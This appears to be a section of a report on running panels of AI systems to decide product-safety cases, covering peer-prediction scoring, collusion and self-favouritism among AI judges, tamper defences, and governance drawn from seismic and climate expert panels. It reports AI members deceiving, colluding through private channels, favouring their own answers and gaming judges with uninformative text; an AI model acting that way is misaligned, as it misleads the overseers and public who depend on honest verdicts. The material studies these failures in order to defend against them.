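Scoring members on their track records requires questions with known answers. *Peer prediction* is meant to work without them. It rewards a report for how well it predicts other members' reports. Honest, well-informed answers all depend on the truth, so they should correlate.

Rewarding systems simply for agreeing doesn't work. Two independent systems that each judge 80% of products correctly agree on 68% of them. If both always answered "meets", they would agree on every product and earn more, but their answers would give the agency no information.

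Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a score that corrects for this. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one member's answer is, first without help and then after reading another member's answer. The member whose answer served as the clue earns

ln P(other's answer, given the clue) − ln P(other's answer)

Suppose the same two systems answer honestly, and half of all products pass. The expert puts the chance that the other system says "meets" at 50% before reading the clue and 68% after reading "meets". The clue scores ln(0.68/0.50), or 0.31, when the two answers match and ln(0.32/0.50), or −0.45, when they don't. An honest system scores 0.066 on average. If it always said "meets" while the other stayed honest, it would average −0.069, and if it reversed all its answers, it would average −0.205.

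Useless equilibria still exist. If every system always says "meets", the expert is certain of each answer in advance, every score is zero, and no system can gain by changing alone. But honest answering scores higher. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if everyone starts from the same beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any system a higher score. A dishonest equilibrium can give the same scores, though. If all the systems swap "meets" and "does not meet", they predict one another just as well, so the swap can't be detected from the scores.

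Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, compare reports over many questions instead. For each pair of members, they count how often both said yes, how often both said no, and how often each said yes alone. They multiply the first two counts and subtract the product of the last two. If two honest members both say yes to four questions, both say no to four, and each say yes alone to one, the result is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If one member always says yes, the result is zero. The payment is the product of the results from two separate batches of questions, so the honest pair earns 225 if the second batch has the same counts.

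Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy whatever the other members do. Their proof assumes that the members' judgments are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which they consider natural because the models run separately. But Kohli's nine models also ran separately and were together worth only about two votes. The method rewards shared errors as if they were knowledge, so two copies that agree on all ten products, five each way, score 5 × 5 = 25 per batch, more than the honest pair.

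In their test, three models with about 7 billion parameters judged whether answers were correct and adjusted their judgments to earn higher payments.

| Test | Best member at the start | Vote at the start | Vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82.9% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.7% | 50.8% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 9.2% | 22.5% |

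The gains on the first two tests are large. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, the final score is still below the 25% expected from guessing. No model was trying to mislead the others, so the experiment shows that the method can improve accuracy but doesn't test whether it resists manipulation.

Qiu and colleagues tested deception by instructing some copies of a model to give misleading answers. An expert with only 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B above the deceptive one on 80% of questions. But the result depends heavily on which expert is paired with which member. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert and Qwen2.5-7B as the member, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions, worse than chance.

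Weak experts often did better than strong ones. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct.

| Size of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the clue helps it less. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when no judge as capable as the panel is available. It also depends on how many members are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and a panel of four, deceptive members scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the panel. The smallest experts sometimes still gave honest members higher scores at that point. The proof doesn't cover members that collude.

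*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reviews, summaries and long answers. Some of its scores compare a text with two references, one for the same task and one for an unrelated task. Generic remarks fit both about equally well, so they score low. The paper uses seven datasets, four of which include human ratings. AI judges matched these ratings best but could be led to give higher scores to texts that contained no new information. Scores based on shared information were much harder to raise this way. An agency that rewards or selects systems by a judge's score should therefore test both whether the judge agrees with people and whether changes that add no information raise the score.

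### What studies find about coordination and favouritism

AI systems that work together may coordinate on a goal other than the one they were given. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In their own experiment, which used ordinary cooperative tasks, the researchers gave two members of a group a private channel but no instruction to favour themselves. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to the rest of the group than it did without the channel. Chance would produce a gain for about half the models, and the extra channel also gives the pair more room to plan. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its own benefit, it gained with 15 models.

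A pair's messages did not reliably indicate its behavior. Some pairs gained an advantage without sending any suspicious messages, and others planned to collude but then acted normally. An owner therefore has to check results as well as messages. Nakamura and colleagues tested two countermeasures, auditing the private channel and verifying members' claims, and both significantly reduced the problem.

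Favouritism is better documented. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, even when the judges didn't know who wrote each answer. Qwen ranked its own answers higher than the others did, although they came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The effect looks more like a preference for familiar text than loyalty, since it doesn't depend on knowing the author.

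The preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models that judge text about images. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cautions that a judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so a fair test has to account for quality. A judge from A's family could favour A in every dispute without intending to.

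### Defences for the panel's owner

Using separate providers keeps a single fault from spreading. If A, B and C come from one company, anyone who tampers with that company's systems controls three of the five votes and the median, and no rule that relies on the majority can help. The agency should therefore count faults by provider, not by system. Any judge or scoring model should come from yet another provider. Separate providers protect against tampering and common interests, but Kohli's results show that they do little to make unintentional errors independent.

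The agency should control every channel open to the members. They should answer in separate sessions, without shared files or memory. If the agency allows an exchange round, it should collect the messages itself, keep a copy, and send every member the same text. The manufacturer's documents are also a channel, because all five members read them and the manufacturer has an interest in the result. The agency should check important claims against the laboratory's own records.

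The agency can check whether a member has changed by hiding products it has already tested in the normal flow, in the same format as the rest. Suppose it gives D 50 of these and investigates if D gets 34 or fewer right. If D is still right 80% of the time, the chance of a false alarm is 3%. If D has dropped to 60%, the agency has a 90% chance of noticing. A change that affects only a few products is much harder to detect, so the agency should include extra test questions about the kinds of products where someone would gain most from a wrong approval. It must keep the results unpublished and should replace the questions regularly. Laboratory tests of randomly chosen new products also help, because every system has answered before anyone knows the result.

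The agency can also use the same questions to detect copying. If E starts making the same mistakes as D, the agency should count them as one member until it knows why.

Finally, the agency should limit how much depends on any one member. The table assumes independent errors and shows what would happen if someone tampered with D so that it always gave the opposite of its honest verdict.

| Procedure | Accuracy with D honest | Accuracy with D reversed |
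|---|---|---|
| D alone | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Two votes each for D and E, one for the others | 82.7% | 57.1% |
| One vote each | 79.9% | 60.5% |

This is a stronger argument for a panel than the small gain in accuracy when everyone is honest. But equal votes would be better than the weighted ones only if the chance of such tampering were above about 45%, so it isn't a strong argument for equal votes. Moderate weights based on measured accuracy are reasonable, as long as no provider holds half the total weight.

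For probabilities, the agency can treat any answer below 5% as 5% and any above 95% as 95%. E's false report of 99.99% would then raise the log-odds mean to 67% instead of 88%, and the limits wouldn't change any of the five original answers.

The agency can also leave out each member in turn and see whether its decision changes. At the 22% from the accuracy-weighted vote, rejecting the product without a test had a slightly lower expected loss than testing it. The figure rises to 53% without D and 46% without E, and in either case the agency should test. If it rejects the product untested, it is therefore relying on both D and E being honest to reduce its expected loss by 0.6.

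## Running the procedure in an institution

The agency now has a panel, a rule for combining its answers, a threshold for laboratory tests and some protection against tampering. It still has to decide which officials run the procedure and what they may change. Two bodies that rely on experts who disagree have published detailed guidance, one for earthquake hazards at nuclear plants and the other for climate change.

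### Conflicting experts on earthquakes

In the 1980s, two major studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Both relied heavily on expert judgment because data on large earthquakes there are scarce. The experts in each study disagreed with one another, and the two studies' average results also differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. The committee published its guidelines in 1997, and engineers call the process SSHAC.

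Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), summarising the committee's work in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, concluded that hazard studies commonly differed because of how people ran them, not because of technical differences. In earlier studies, responsibility for the combined result was too diffuse. Some experts had to both defend their own models and judge everyone's. Before the work began, sponsors had also chosen inflexible formulas for combining the answers.

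In SSHAC, *proponents* argue for a particular model and answer challenges to it. *Evaluators* impartially assess all the data and competing models, and *integrators* build the combined estimate from what they find defensible. The same people usually evaluate and integrate, so the main separation is between them and the proponents. An evaluator may temporarily act as a proponent if everyone present knows. According to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), some evaluators who did this revealed weaknesses in their own models or even proposed dropping them.

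| Level | Who evaluates and integrates | How they learn about competing models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | From existing data and publications |
| 2 | A small team | They also contact the models' proponents |
| 3 | A larger team | Proponents defend their models at formal workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, with a facilitator | Proponents defend their models at formal workshops |

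Every level requires independent reviewers. The cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC generally treats Levels 3 and 4 as equally reassuring to a regulator.

Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus among experts. Experts may all believe in the same value, all believe in the same probability distribution, agree that a distribution represents their group, or agree that it represents the informed scientific community. SSHAC seeks the last kind, which is potentially the easiest to reach because experts can keep their differing scientific opinions about earthquakes.

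This aim also changes how evaluators treat outliers. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view 20%. If the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would share it, a weight of 1% represents the community better. Under the 2018 guidelines, evaluators should leave out interpretations they consider indefensible and record why, rather than give them a small weight to look inclusive.

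An AI panel needs a different standard because the agency wants to know whether a product burns. When AI systems share errors, the proportion that give an answer is poor evidence that it is correct. The agency should therefore weigh an answer given by only one system according to that system's record and the evidence it cites.

### Criticism and revision

The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured the full range of defensible views. Confidence in a study comes from following the process and from a closing letter in which the reviewers confirm that the team did so and justified its technical choices. A procedure can still produce stable results that are wrong. A review published by the National Academies credited SSHAC with a consistent way to gather and combine expert opinion, but noted that this differs from calculating the hazard.

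The process met strong criticism in Switzerland, where a Level 4 study called PEGASOS assessed four nuclear sites. J.-U. Klügel published an attack on it in 2005, and critics argued that its results needed correction before they could be useful for decisions. Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) answered him in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*. They had ties to the method. One of them, Kevin Coppersmith, had helped write the original committee's summary, and he and Julian Bommer later co-wrote the 2018 guidelines.

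The NRC revised its guidance in 2012 and 2018, after many more studies had used the process. Even a Level 1 study now needs at least two reviewers who follow the work throughout, because a fault found only at the end may force the team to repeat almost everything. The 2018 guidelines also explain when to update an old study. These revisions made the process clearer and easier to check, but they could not show that its estimates were accurate. The agency is better placed than the NRC to check accuracy, since it can compare its panel's answers with laboratory results.

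### How climate scientists report confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also has to report findings on which experts differ. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and, separately, the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors then use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which is a qualitative judgment and not a probability.

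Keeping evidence and agreement separate works well for AI panels. If all five systems on a panel approve a product without citing a relevant test, agreement is high but evidence is limited. A report that gave only the vote would make the approval look much better supported than it is.

When authors can estimate a probability, they use a second scale. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, "very likely" means 90% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The agency's mean of 48% falls in that range, but no system gave a probability between 20% and 65%, so the report should give the individual probabilities as well as the mean.

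Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. Budescu and colleagues tested the terms on 25 groups in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to a summary by Fordham University, most participants read "very likely" as around 70%. When the numbers were added to the words, readers interpreted the most extreme terms correctly twice as often. Budescu (2016) also proposed letting authors give a narrower range where the data justify it, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

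Such misreadings could change the agency's decisions. "Likely" covers probabilities on both sides of the 83% at which approval becomes better than rejection. An official who read "very likely" as 70% when the panel's figure was 96% would order a test that the agency's thresholds make unnecessary. The agency should report the number and the range of individual answers.

### Who owns the question and who may change the rule

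The SSHAC roles give the agency a way to divide the work.

| SSHAC role | Equivalent in the agency |
|---|---|
| Sponsor, who commissions the study but stays out of its technical judgments | The head of licensing, who owns the question and sets the cost of each mistake |
| Resource experts, who present data impartially | Laboratory and records staff, who supply the documents |
| Proponents | The five AI systems |
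| Evaluators and integrators | Two or three officials, who check the evidence and apply the rule |
| Peer reviewers | Auditors from outside the licensing department |

Treating the AI systems as proponents reminds officials to challenge the systems' reasons, even when the answers sound neutral. The head of licensing decides what to ask, including which edition of the fire standard applies. If the officials find the question ambiguous, they can send it back, preferably before anyone has seen a verdict.

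The agency has to choose the rule before anyone sees the answers, because three reasonable rules lead to three different decisions in this case. A simple majority vote approves the product. The arithmetic mean, 48%, leads to a laboratory test. The accuracy-weighted vote, 22%, slightly favors rejection over a test. An official who saw the answers first could pick any of these outcomes and then make a respectable argument for the rule that produces it.

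A tie also lets someone decide the case by choosing the rule for ties after the systems have answered. If C declines to answer, the other four systems split two to two. Following the system with the best record means rejecting the product, while treating the tie as unresolved means testing it.

The agency can test several formulas on its 200 products and keep the one that works best. A seismic study usually has no set of similar cases with known answers, so its integrators have to rely on judgment. Budnitz and colleagues' criticism of inflexible formulas therefore doesn't count against this advice. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to agree on a process for handling different views before a specific dispute arises.

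The agency can keep some flexibility by also setting the exceptions in advance. For example, if officials discover that the systems used an outdated standard, they can restart the case or send the product to the laboratory, but they are not allowed to switch to another formula for that product.

Changing the rule permanently should take more than one person. The officials who run the panel can propose a change and test it on past products, the auditors can check the test, and the head of licensing can approve it. The new version should apply only to products that manufacturers submit after the change. Otherwise, someone could change the rule to get a product already under review approved or rejected.

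### What to record and how to report dissent

SSHAC requires enough documentation for an outside reviewer to reproduce the analysis. An AI panel can only partly meet this standard. Anyone with the saved answers can repeat the vote or the average exactly, but asking the systems again may produce different answers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if repeated runs produce the same distribution of results. They also note that a provider may update or withdraw a closed model. The agency should therefore save every answer when it arrives. If it uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it can also store that version.

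For each product, the log should contain:

- the exact question, the instructions and the documents that the systems received;
- each system's version and settings, and the date;
- every first answer with its probability and reasons, and any later revision;
- the version of the rule, the result it gave and the final decision;
- any departure from the rule, with the reason and the name of the official who approved it;
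- the true outcome, if the agency learns it.

A three-to-two split does not mean that the minority has a 40% chance of being right. In this case, the accuracy-weighted vote put the chance at 78%. The agency should therefore report how often similar minorities have been right before, once it has enough cases, along with the minority's strongest reason. An entry for this product might read:

> Three systems estimate a 65% to 70% probability that the product meets the standard, and two estimate 15% to 20%. According to those two, the manufacturer tested a thicker panel than the one it sells. Evidence is limited and agreement is low. The average probability is 48%, so the agency will test the product.

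The entry gives the manufacturer a specific claim to answer and the auditors something to check later. If laboratory tests keep confirming objections about mismatched panels, the agency should require its officials to check thickness before consulting the systems.

In SSHAC's most elaborate studies, the facilitator has final responsibility for the process and shares intellectual responsibility for the results with the experts. An AI system can't share responsibility, so all of it falls on people. The head of licensing answers for the question and the costs, the leader of the panel team answers for the process, and the official who signs the decision answers for the decision. That official should have to cite the evidence, because agreement among three of five systems doesn't explain why a product is safe. The official must also have the power to refuse the panel's result, just as a regulator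 may reject a SSHAC study that followed every step.

### A trial on past cases

Before the panel affects any real decision, the agency should test it on products whose laboratory results it already has. Past approvals and rejections are a poor substitute because they may repeat officials' mistakes. Even carefully prepared answer keys contain errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test sets that found at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. If such errors happen to match mistakes made by either the panel or its best member, they can outweigh a small difference between the two.

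The trial should compare the panel with the best single system at equal cost, including staff time. If the panel needs five paid answers per product, the agency should also try D with five attempts, or with more time to reason, or spend the same money on a stronger model.

Suppose the agency gives D and E two votes each and the others one. If their errors are independent, this panel is right on 82.7% of products, compared with 80% for D alone. The extra correct verdicts save about 1.6 per product, assuming that half of all products pass, that the panel improves equally on products that pass and those that fail, and that the agency acts on the verdicts without testing. If the panel costs more than that per product over D alone, it isn't worth using.

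The agency has far too few products to show that the gain is real. The panel and D disagree on only about 17% of products, and only those products help determine which is better. The "lead" in the table is the number of these that the panel gets right minus the number that D gets right. The last column gives the smallest lead that would arise less than 5% of the time, in either direction, if the two were equally good.

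| Tested products | Different verdicts | Expected lead of the panel | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 200 | 33 | 5 | 13 |
| 1,800 | 302 | 48 | 36 |

If the agency uses two thirds of its 200 products to choose the panel and the weights, it has 67 left for the comparison. Typically, the panel would then be right on six of the 11 disputed products and D on five, which is almost no evidence of which is better. Even with all 200, a typical result would be 19 to 14, and two equally good procedures would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The agency would need about 1,800 tested products to have an 80% chance of a clear result.

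The panel and D may still differ in quality after an undecided trial, but the agency has no measured gain in accuracy to justify the panel's extra cost. Using D for the verdict is therefore the sensible default, unless the agency wants the panel for another reason, such as protection against tampering with D.

### A period alongside existing practice

If the panel does well enough in the trial, it should run alongside the agency's existing practice for a while. Officials decide on each product as before, without seeing the panel's result, and the panel team records what the panel would have done. This shows how the procedure handles problems that may be missing from a curated set of past cases, such as unreadable documents, systems that decline to answer, and products unlike any in the trial.

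During this period, the agency should send the laboratory a random sample of the products on which the officials and the panel disagree, and a smaller sample of those on which they agree. If it tests only the products that officials doubt, it will never learn whether the panel was right to question a product the officials confidently approved.

The agency should then let officials see the panel's result in a randomly chosen half of cases and compare their decisions with those in the other half. The panel's effect depends on how officials use it, since they may ignore a good panel or do harm by always following a flawed one. In the Swedish mammography trial, the arbiters rarely acted on the AI system's flags, which a test on past images could not have shown.

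### Audit and re-testing

Once the panel is in use, auditors should regularly draw random entries from the log, including unanimous ones, and check that the officials followed the rule and that the cited documents support the reasons. SSHAC reviewers have a similarly limited role, judging whether the team has justified its choices rather than whether they would have made the same ones.

Under the SSHAC rules for updating a study, a small team first carries out a Level 1 study with the new information and compares it with the existing study. Depending on the result, the owner keeps the existing study, revises the affected part, adapts a regional study to a particular site, or starts again.

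The most common change the agency faces will be a new version of one of the systems. The agency should run the new version on the trial products, then recalculate the system's accuracy and its error correlation with every other panel member. A more accurate version can still add less to the panel than the old one did if its mistakes are more like the other systems' mistakes. If only one system has changed, the agency can revise that system's weight. If several have changed, or the fire standard has, it should repeat the whole trial. It should run a separate trial for any new type of product.

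Small trials also limit what re-testing can detect. If the old and new versions of D differ on a fifth of the 200 products, the agency will probably notice a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy but miss a drop of three. It should therefore keep recording outcomes after the new version goes into use. It also needs a fallback rule in case a provider withdraws the old version before the new one has passed. Without D, the panel has four members and can tie, so the rule must include a tie-break.

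### Documented use

Little seems to have been published about institutions that use several language models in this way, so other institutions have few results to learn from. Courts, hospitals and companies may be doing it without reporting it.

CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends using several models to make AI systems more reliable. Designers can take the majority's answer, accept a result only when all the models agree, or let a person decide. The guide warns that development effort grows in proportion to the number of models. Its examples are a programming library, an Amazon fraud detection service and an IBM tool for analysing language. None of them is a public body deciding cases, but the guide is not a survey of who uses such systems. The guide gives no results, and Microsoft's announcement of its Council feature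 gave no benchmark results either.

The best-documented precedent in a public body comes from weather forecasting. Each year, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a comparison of its own forecasts with those of individual models, including the models that outperform it. An agency that runs a panel could publish the same comparison between its decisions and those of its best single system, whichever does better.
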